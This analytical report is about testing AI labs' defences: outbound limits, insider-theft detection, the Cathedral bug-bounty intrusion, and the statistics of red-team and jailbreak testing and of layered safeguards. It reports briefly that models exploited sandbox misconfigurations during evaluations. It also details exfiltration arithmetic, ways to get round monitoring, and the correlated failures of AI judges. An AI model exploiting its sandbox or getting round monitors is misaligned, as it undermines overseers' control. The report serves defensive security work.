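| Location checks on privileged actions | Make stolen credentials useless outside the company's network | A valid test credential fails from an outside address |

If a lab limits outbound data, the share of the weights that a thief can get out is the daily limit times the number of days until the defenders act, divided by the size of the file. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes), 50 gigabytes a day can leave without setting off an alarm, and the defenders need four days to notice and cut the connection. The thief gets 200 gigabytes, or 10% of the weights. If the limit were 1,000 gigabytes a day because the cluster has a lot of legitimate traffic, the thief would have the whole file in two days, two days before the defenders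 cut the connection.

A limit on outbound data can therefore work as designed and still be too high. The test has to measure the defenders' response time as well as the limit, and the time a theft would take should be calculated for the smallest version of the model worth stealing. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. Anthropic found that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

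At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. Software can check all of this in seconds, but it is harder to know whether the second person reads the reason. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes this problem among staff who review commands written by coding agents. Their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command they see is harmless. People who approve access to weights may have the same problem. A lab could find out by occasionally submitting test requests with bad reasons and counting the approvals.

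To check whether fewer accounts have standing access to the weights, the lab needs to count them in the access system rather than rely on its own paperwork. If the system lists 80 accounts that can reach the weights and the approved list has 60, the lab has to explain the other 20. The count should include automated accounts, since software agents may hold many of them.

### Tests without published results

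Anthropic has written more about these tests than most developers. In 2025 it said it used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights, and that penetration testers would keep probing its infrastructure for weaknesses that could expose the weights. An outside audit of its early ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions" for improvement. The company did not publish what the attackers achieved, how long they had or what the auditors suggested.

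| Test or check | What Anthropic has made public | What it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests and simulated attacks | That they take place | Any result |
| Outside audit of the ASL-3 design | That it led to suggestions | The suggestions, and whether Anthropic adopted them |
| Security certifications, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 | That it holds them | Any attempt on the weights as part of them |
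| Automated network tests | What they check | How often they fail |
| Exit criteria for the 2026 hardening effort | That most teams had met them by early summer | The criteria |
| Search for escapes from test environments, 2026 | No breakouts, but several misconfigurations | Details of the misconfigurations |

The certifications have some value because they required audits, and an auditor can find safeguards that a company has documented but not implemented. But confirming that a company reviews its access list every quarter doesn't show that a criminal group would fail to get the weights.

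Of the tests on the list, the automated network tests come closest to continuous testing. In April 2026, Anthropic described tests that run, where appropriate, when staff change infrastructure code. If two machines should not be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't. This is a small check, but it can catch a mistake the day somebody makes it, while an annual penetration test might find it months later.

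The appendices on weight security in Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports list ten safeguards. The February appendix gives no test results. In the August report, as ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Anthropic has a good reason to keep weaknesses secret, but any given safeguard on the list is more likely than not to have a limitation that readers can't see.

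A lab could publish the outcome of an attack exercise without revealing the method. For example, it might report that four outside testers with an ordinary engineer's access worked for 30 days and didn't reach a dummy weight file, and that the defenders first noticed the testers on day 3 and removed them on day 5. Attackers would learn little from this, but other outsiders would learn more than they can from a list of ten safeguards, especially if the lab repeated the exercise and published the results even in bad years.

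### The 2026 hardening effort

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic says it did this because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls weren't built for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

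The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It retired old configurations and shared services, and expanded monitoring of individual machines. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

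Taking that many engineers off products is expensive, so it is good evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the effort worked, because Anthropic has not said how many accounts had standing access before and after, or whether anyone tried to get data out of a cluster after the default block was turned on. The effort also shows that the safeguards described in 2025 left much to do. Two-person approval was already in place then, but a year later the company still had standing accounts to remove.

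Anthropic has published one set of findings in outline. Since developing Mythos Preview, it has had its own models look for weaknesses in the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) where it trains and tests them. After the July incidents, it also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still fixing these at the end of August. The checks were aimed only at models getting out, but poor isolation can also help thieves get in.

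The effort also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents happened.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that they took under 12 hours.

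The agents got in through weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced AI models. In a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral called this a sign of a serious mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

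Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it differently. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese report on the Post's story, the company said that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then reached limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach the weights, the code of the AI systems, or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose all it had done.

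According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), the company also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

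Both accounts of how long the attack took may be right. Twelve hours could be the time the agents needed once they turned to the commercial software, excluding the earlier days of failed attempts. For a defender, the longer figure is a better guide to the effort the whole operation takes, and the shorter one shows how quickly an attack can succeed once the attacker finds a weak supplier.

The intrusion provides almost no evidence about how well the weights are protected. Nothing public indicates that Cathedral tried to reach them, so its failure to do so isn't evidence that the limits on outbound data or the two-person approvals work. The intrusion does show that an outsider could get a foothold in the company, and internal messages and personnel data could help someone plan a second attack. Anthropic detected some of the activity without help, but the phrase "part of" implies that it missed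 the rest, and the time between the first entry and the first alert is not public.

Anthropic could turn the incident into a proper test by giving new testers the access that Cathedral obtained and asking them to steal a dummy weight file. If they fail, Anthropic will learn something about the barriers between its business systems and its weights. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Before reconnecting software like this, a lab should repeat the original attempt itself, since a supplier can be wrong about its own repair.

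### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was probably in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contained the ASL-3 standard. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Copies of Claude's weights sit in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
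3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. Protecting a machine's contents from someone with that access is extremely difficult, so such a team could probably extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario fell outside the policy, which had excluded sophisticated insiders since an update on 14 May 2025. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve it.

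Much of the disagreement is about the word "insider". If it includes suppliers' staff with access to the machines, most of the people Habryka was worried about are outside the threats the policy covers. If it means only Anthropic's own workers, a team at Google counts as an ordinary corporate espionage team, which Anthropic has promised in the policy to protect against. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, rather than the 50 to 100 that most readers would expect. Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider threats to support the broad reading.

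Karnofsky then narrowed this, writing that he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". On that reading, a data-centre executive without authorisation is no longer excluded, and Habryka's original argument applies again. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he wasn't confident.

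Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and few readers would count a Google executive as an Anthropic employee. Whether Anthropic fell short is much less clear, because the fourth step is a claim about what attackers could do, and nobody has published a test of it. Habryka did not consider the situation especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think a theft worth attempting in the next year.

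A test could settle the factual part of the argument. With a cloud company's agreement, testers could get the same physical access as its staff to a spare machine running a dummy model, and try to extract the model within a fixed time. Settling the disagreement about wording would take a clearer policy. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the change as the policy's most significant update yet. The old version listed required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. Anthropic now says those lists were too rigid. But the definition of sophisticated insiders in its February 2026 report still refers to "systems that process model weights" and doesn't mention suppliers' staff, so the same argument could start again.

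### Limits on a realistic attack

Testers can't attack a lab's live systems as freely as a thief would. They might crash servers that customers depend on, and copying the real weights would create another copy to protect. Testers usually try to steal a dummy file instead, which is the same size as the weights and stored under the same rules. Someone has to check just before the exercise that the dummy's settings match those of the real store, because a dummy with stricter permissions would make the weights seem safer than they are.

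A full replica of the network is safer to attack than the live systems but less realistic, because it won't contain the forgotten accounts and old connections that build up in a working company. Anthropic found enough of these to make removing old configurations part of its 2026 effort. A lab can run tests that might cause damage on the replica and run harmless checks, such as attempted connections to unapproved addresses, on the live systems.

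Suppliers own some of the infrastructure, and a lab needs their permission to attack it. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing, but this requirement doesn't show how the tests went. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could even check whether a data centre's camera coverage and access records were accurate. A lab could ask for joint exercises in its hosting contracts. If a supplier refuses, the lab should record that part of its defences as untested.

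No lab can reproduce a state attacker's full resources. An exercise with ten testers and a budget of $1 million would match RAND's third class of attacker, but the fifth class has 1,000 people and $1 billion. Those attackers also have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, so their best techniques can't appear in a test plan. RAND found that experts disagree widely even about what states can do. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

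Test results also go out of date. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. As safeguards against misuse improve, people who can no longer get what they want from the model through an account also have more reason to steal it.

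To test its defences against states, a lab can assume that they will get through the outer defences and start the test from there. Testers might begin with control of an engineer's laptop, or of one server in the same cluster as the weights, and the lab would measure how far they get and how soon the defenders notice. This shows how well the inner defences withstand the testers' own methods, but not how likely a state is to reach that starting point or what it would try next.

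## Testing defences against insiders

A theft test that starts from an engineer's laptop usually assumes an outsider has taken it over, but the engineer could also be the thief. Defenders would then have no stolen password to notice, and nearly everything the thief does would look like ordinary work until the files leave the company.

Known cases of insider theft are rare, so a lab can't learn from experience what share of thieves it catches. Insiders may also know the defences well. For example, Anthropic redacts its public security roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee.

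Insider exercises also affect colleagues. A tester who asks to borrow a coworker's badge deceives someone who has done nothing wrong, and analysts looking for the staged theft may read innocent people's messages. Staff who feel tricked may be less willing to report real concerns later.

### Fifty false alarms for two thieves

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets. Its detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 thieves and 0.01 × 4,998 ≈ 50 innocent people. Only about 3.5% of the people it flags have stolen anything, even though its error rates seem low.

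If the lab ran the detector every month and the errors were independent, it would get about 600 false alarms a year and flag about 570 innocent people at least once. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group of people whose jobs involve odd hours or large downloads.

A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it keeps 90% of the thieves on the list and clears 95% of the innocent people, the list shrinks to about 1.6 thieves and 2.5 innocent people, few enough to investigate properly. The lab can also run the detector on fewer people. If both thieves are among 60 people who can reach the model weights, the detector will wrongly flag 0.6 people on average instead of 50. This is another reason to reduce access to the weights, but the lab can't narrow the search this way for secrets that thousands of staff can read.

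A lab can estimate the false-alarm rate of a detector of insider theft by running it on ordinary activity and investigating what it flags, since nearly everyone at the company is innocent. There are too few real thieves to measure the detection rate this way, so the lab has to stage thefts and count how many the detector catches.

### How known cases came to light

Linwei Ding was building his own AI company in China while working as a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

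According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips, software and data centres to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Spread evenly over a year, that is about eight pages per working day. Uploads that small would never trigger a limit on outbound data that could stop someone copying model weights.

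Google already kept records that could have exposed Ding. According to the Justice Department's indictment, it recorded employees' badge use, the internet addresses they logged in from, and file transfers to services such as Google Drive. But security staff looked closely only after a tip on 29 December 2023 about Ding's activities in Beijing. The Wire China reports that they then went through the logs from his work laptop and found hundreds of uploaded files. Ding had begun copying files about 19 months before the tip and had resigned three days before it.

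The Verge Today's *Google engineer indictment ai trade secrets china doj* reports that Ding resigned after Google began asking him about his uploads, so the company may have noticed some of the copying before the tip. According to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), prosecutors alleged that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Routinely comparing badge scans with login locations might have exposed this at the time. A lab can test this check by having one volunteer scan another volunteer's badge while the badge's owner logs in from another city.

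xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files that July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, the company discovered the copying within weeks by reviewing logs from its security software. A complaint gives one side of a dispute, and that applies to xAI's account of its own monitoring as well as to its accusations.

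The OpenAI case is also unproven. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI determined someone had installed it around 28 September. The company says it used its own models to trace the device to one of its engineers, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

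Prosecutors charged the engineer with one count of secretly recording conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. He is not charged with espionage. The judge who ordered his release on bond in November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

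Prosecutors allege that there were warning signs, but a detector that looked for them would flag a lot of innocent people. According to the prosecutors, cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it, and he had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Employees walk past meeting rooms all day, and new ones often ask where things are.

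It is easier to test whether the company would find a hidden listening device. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included regular sweeps for such devices. A lab that does these sweeps could hide a dummy recorder with no microphone in an executive meeting room and time how long it takes to be found.

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed that contractors had misused an API key to reach Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that this route was open for several weeks and that for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running there without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

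That same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Members reportedly got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a data breach at the recruiting start-up Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment. The two reports may describe the same incident. A lab could reproduce the access SiliconANGLE described by giving a test contractor's login to several testers in different places and checking whether anyone notices.

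| Case | Status | What revealed it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned | A tip, followed by a search of old logs | About 19 months after copying began |
| xAI engineer | Allegation in a civil suit | A review of security logs, according to xAI | Weeks |
| OpenAI engineer | Criminal charge; pleaded not guilty | Discovery of the recorder | About two days after installation |
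| Contractors using Anthropic's models | Confirmed by Anthropic | An outside tip | Up to several weeks |

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often monitoring works, and they leave out every insider nobody caught. But tips revealed two of the four, including the only one that has led to a conviction. A lab should therefore test its tip line as well as its monitoring software. Someone unknown to the security team could report a staged theft, and the lab could measure how long an analyst takes to open the right logs.

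### Planting thefts in company data

Because real thieves are scarce, researchers have inserted simulated ones into records of ordinary work. The largest effort was a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes a test on records from a real company, where about 5,500 people produced roughly 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A separate red team wrote the malicious activity and inserted it into the data, and the researchers then tried to find it.

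The researchers ranked "user-days", meaning everything one person did in one day, from most to least suspicious. Their best result, over two months of data, was an area under the curve of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen malicious user-day would rank above a randomly chosen innocent one 97.9% of the time. In one day's ranking of 5,500 people, the remaining 2.1% would put about 115 innocent colleagues above an average thief, and an analyst with time to check 20 names would often miss the thief.

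The researchers also found that malicious activity was up to 65 times as common in the 50 highest-ranked user-days as in the data as a whole. At that rate, if one user-day in 3,250 were malicious, the 50 would include one real case. This is much better than choosing at random, but analysts would still have 49 false alarms to clear.

The experiment's main strength is that it used real innocent behaviour, including the strange things that honest employees do. The thefts were planted by a red team, which can plant only the kinds of theft it thinks of, and the inserted activity may contain small inconsistencies that a detector learns to recognise. Results on planted thefts are therefore probably an upper limit on how well the same detector would do against a careful insider who behaves differently.

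Few companies will share their employees' records, so Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, which studies insider threats, helped create artificial ones for the DARPA programme. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the approach and its limitations. Software generates an imaginary company whose employees log in, send email, browse the web and copy files to removable drives. Some follow scripts for insider attacks. In one script, an employee visits job websites, then copies files to a thumb drive before leaving for a competitor.

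The CERT datasets became a common benchmark, perhaps because they put nobody's privacy at risk and let everyone test a detector on the same data. But the proportion of malicious insiders varies greatly between releases. Release 4.2 has 1,000 employees and 70 malicious insiders, while release 6.2 has 4,000 employees and only five. The table shows how the detector from the earlier example, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would perform on each.

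| Population | Thieves | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT release 4.2 | 70 of 1,000 | 63 | 9 | 87% |
| CERT release 6.2 | 5 of 4,000 | 4.5 | 40 | 10% |
| The imaginary lab | 2 of 5,000 | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A researcher who tested it only on release 4.2 could truthfully report that 87% of its alarms were correct, but a lab that bought it on that basis would find a much smaller share correct in its own use. Anyone quoting a result from these datasets should give the release and both error rates.

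Artificial employees are also more regular than real ones, so an attack stands out more. The scripts describe an office of the early 2010s, with no training clusters and no AI agents acting on an employee's behalf. A thief who followed Ding's pattern, copying for a year and then waiting eight months to leave, would be hard to find with a detector trained to look for thumb drive use in an employee's last few weeks.

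A lab can avoid some of these problems by planting activity in its own systems. It could create an account for a test employee with a realistic role, let it build up a few months of normal work, and then use it to copy marked dummy documents to an outside account at about eight pages a day. Another test employee's account could copy the same documents in one night. If the analysts find only the faster copying, the lab will know that its detector depends on volume.

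Someone outside the security team has to know which accounts are fake, so that the exercise can't become cover for a real theft. The lab should also tell all staff in advance that such exercises take place, without giving dates, and promise not to discipline anyone for being fooled. Telling staff makes the test slightly less realistic, but it means they know they may be tested.

### Changing promises about insiders

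Testers also need to know which insiders a lab claims it can stop, and Anthropic has narrowed its claim. Until May 2025, the security standard for its ASL-3 level explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The 14 May update that Karnofsky cited widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the policy, describes this as a minor revision.

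Under the new wording, a red team acting as a skilled employee with access to the systems that handle weights could steal a dummy model without showing that Anthropic had missed its standard. The company activated ASL-3 later that month, so the standard it claimed to meet was easier than the one it had published in March.

Anthropic left these insiders out of the standard, but its non-binding plans from October 2024 still included defences against them, such as clearance levels for staff, rewards for reporting risks, exercises that simulate an insider attack, and fake model weights as bait. Bait should help with the base-rate problem because hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a fake weight file, so an alarm on one should produce few false positives. An insider who knows where the bait is can avoid it, though, so the lab should run the test once with a tester who has been at the company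 long enough to have heard about the bait.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 sets broader aims, but mostly as recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi's commentary, the most demanding recommendation applies to AI that can automate research in key fields. Developers of such AI should be able to argue strongly that no group of users, including malicious employees with maximum access, will cause substantial new catastrophic harm with it. This would cover the people whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. However, thezvi finds it unclear how far Anthropic will try to meet the recommendations if its competitors don't.

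Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, the company would keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic counts AI models as insiders as well as people, so the same system would monitor both an engineer and the agents working for that engineer.

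"Moving toward" is too vague to test, since almost any new log would count. A lab with this goal could choose 50 critical actions at random each month, such as opening a weight file or changing training data, and check that the central records contain all of them. It should draw this sample from the systems where the actions happened, not from the central records. Staged insider thefts would then show whether the AI that reads the records can detect them. The staff who maintain that AI should be among the simulated thieves, since they are best placed to switch it off or train it to ignore them.

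### How closely to watch staff

The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that developers log and monitor user behaviour and look for anomalies. The Google case is probably the best argument for this. The company had the logs for more than a year before anyone used them to find the main theft, and software that checked them continuously might have found it in weeks. A complete record can also clear an innocent employee or show exactly what a guilty one took. As AI agents do more of a lab's work under their users' accounts, it becomes harder to tell what happened without such a record.

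The harms of monitoring fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. After fifty false alarms, somebody may have read the files and messages of fifty colleagues, and an investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and about 23,000 workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress. It studied the monitoring of job performance, so its results don't show whether security monitoring prevents theft, but security monitoring probably increases stress too.

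A more serious objection for an AI lab is that monitoring can discourage people from speaking up. Anthropic has a policy that lets employees report possible breaches of its safety commitments and protects them from retaliation, and in 2026 it added a way to ask informal questions first. An employee who believes that AI reads every message may not ask. Monitoring could also make security worse, because tips exposed two of the four cases above, and staff who resent being watched may be less likely to report a colleague who is acting strangely.

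A central archive of everything a lab does to develop its models would itself be worth stealing, because a spy could use it to learn which experiments worked and who has access to what. The analysts who can search the archive would have some of the widest access in the company, and could misuse that access to look up a rival or an ex-partner.

On balance, the case for closely monitoring staff is strong around the most valuable secrets and weak elsewhere. A lab can log every access to weights, training code and sensitive research documents without reading everyone's private conversations. Ding's uploads would have appeared in such logs. Anthropic already protects weights by requiring approval from two people, and a lab could require the same before an analyst opens a named colleague's messages. It should not monitor the channels staff use to make safety complaints.

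These limits need testing too. An authorised tester on the security team could try to look up a colleague without giving a reason, or to read a dummy complaint in the reporting channel. If either attempt works, staff have good reason to distrust the system. The lab could also tell employees how many people it flagged, investigated and cleared each year, which would help them judge whether the monitoring justifies the burden on them.

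## Reading the results

Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a safeguard and never succeed. The safeguard may have no weakness that they could have found, or it may fail once in every 200 attempts, in which case there was still a 22% chance that none of the 300 would succeed. Before deciding whether such a result is good enough, a lab needs to work out how often the safeguard could still fail.

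### What 300 clean attempts allow

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, according to the statistical rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts with no successes.

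Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the upper limit is higher because there are fewer people. If a lab's 300 attempts are split equally among ten kinds of attack, each kind gets 30, and its success rate could be as high as about 10% even if all 30 fail.

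*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before accepting that there was none. In jailbreak tests, the model that grades the answers is a weak point. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that their grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader judged 167 of those to be successful attacks. Counting the unjudged answers as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards they tested.

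A test also covers far fewer cases than real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a rare failure does not appear in a test of m cases but appears at least once in N real ones. If the failure occurs in a fraction ε of cases, the chance is (1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 97% chance of not appearing in a test of 300 cases but appearing in a deployment of 100,000.

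Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each question, even if it usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, so they could extrapolate from the ten highest. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They assumed that attackers don't adapt.

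### Attackers who learn and tests that don't match

The rule of three applies only to independent attempts, and a determined attacker's attempts are not independent because the attacker learns from each failure. If 300 people try once each and all fail, the result helps estimate how likely a first attempt is to succeed, but it is very weak evidence about one person's 300th attempt.

For this reason, counting testers is often better than counting attempts. Before the bounty rounds that Cunningham and colleagues compared, Anthropic had 183 people spend more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Even so, up to 1.6% of similar people might find one given similar time and rewards. Later rounds against the same general design did produce four jailbreaks that got answers to every question.

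Attempts can also depend on each other because they share an idea. If the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations nearly always succeed or fail together, then n is closer to 10. The upper limit is about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for a sample this small.)

A larger sample won't help if the test cases differ from real attacks. Suppose a fifth of real attacks are of a kind missing from the test, and half of those succeed. The real success rate is then at least 10%, however many test attacks the safeguards stop. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a gap like this in a set of 174 rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or patch them. In a collection from areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity,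 they missed 53%.

A subtler problem arises when the testers decide as they go when to stop. A team might patch the safeguard after every successful attack, restart its count from zero and stop at its first run of 300 attempts without a success. If the patches achieve nothing and attacks still succeed 1% of the time, each new count has about a 5% chance of reaching 300. On average the team will need about twenty starts, and will then report a clean run for a safeguard that is no better than before.

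*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks the result. In a trial on records of coding agents, the method needed about 3,000 correctly labelled sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. The method assumes that the test cases come from real use or differ from it in a known way. This assumption is reasonable for accidents, but attackers choose their inputs in ways the developer doesn't know.

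The pass mark should also allow for several attackers. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) tested whether a single team could identify people in anonymised search data, but assumed that five teams would attack with similar strategies. It therefore set the limit for its one team at 0.47%, below the acceptable risk if only one team were attacking.

### When two layers are worth one

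If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets through both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second safeguard adds nothing and 10% get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the cases in between. With failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the failures, the share that gets through is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

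If two safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and their failures have correlation ρ, the share of attempts that gets past both is 1% + 9% × ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% expected if the failures were independent.

The error gets worse with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the arithmetic in favor of layering. Five independent layers that each fail 1% of the time have a combined failure rate of one in ten billion. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that all five share, the combined rate can't be lower than one in a thousand.

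Shared weaknesses are likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A model, a classifier and an automated red team that all derive from one base model could have even more weaknesses in common.

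Yang's measurements show both situations. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43. The set of rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but paired with a judge it missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. That 1.3% is seven joint misses out of 560 actions, too few to establish independence, and no attacker was adapting to the defences. Still, a lab with one AI judge would probably gain more from adding decent rules than from adding a second judge.

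A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud systems, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extension caught nothing that had slipped past any combination of three judges.

A lab can test how its safeguard layers combine by setting each one to record its verdict without blocking, then sending the same attacks through all of them. When two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, about 10 attacks would get past both if the misses were independent, and 100 would if they overlapped completely. A sample of 100 attacks is too small because, at the same miss rates, two independent layers would both miss three or more attacks, instead of the expected one, about 8% of the time.

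The lab should also send the same attacks to the model without safeguards. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but had almost no effect on how many attacks succeeded. The model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway, so the 64% block rate mostly reflected how weak the attacks were.

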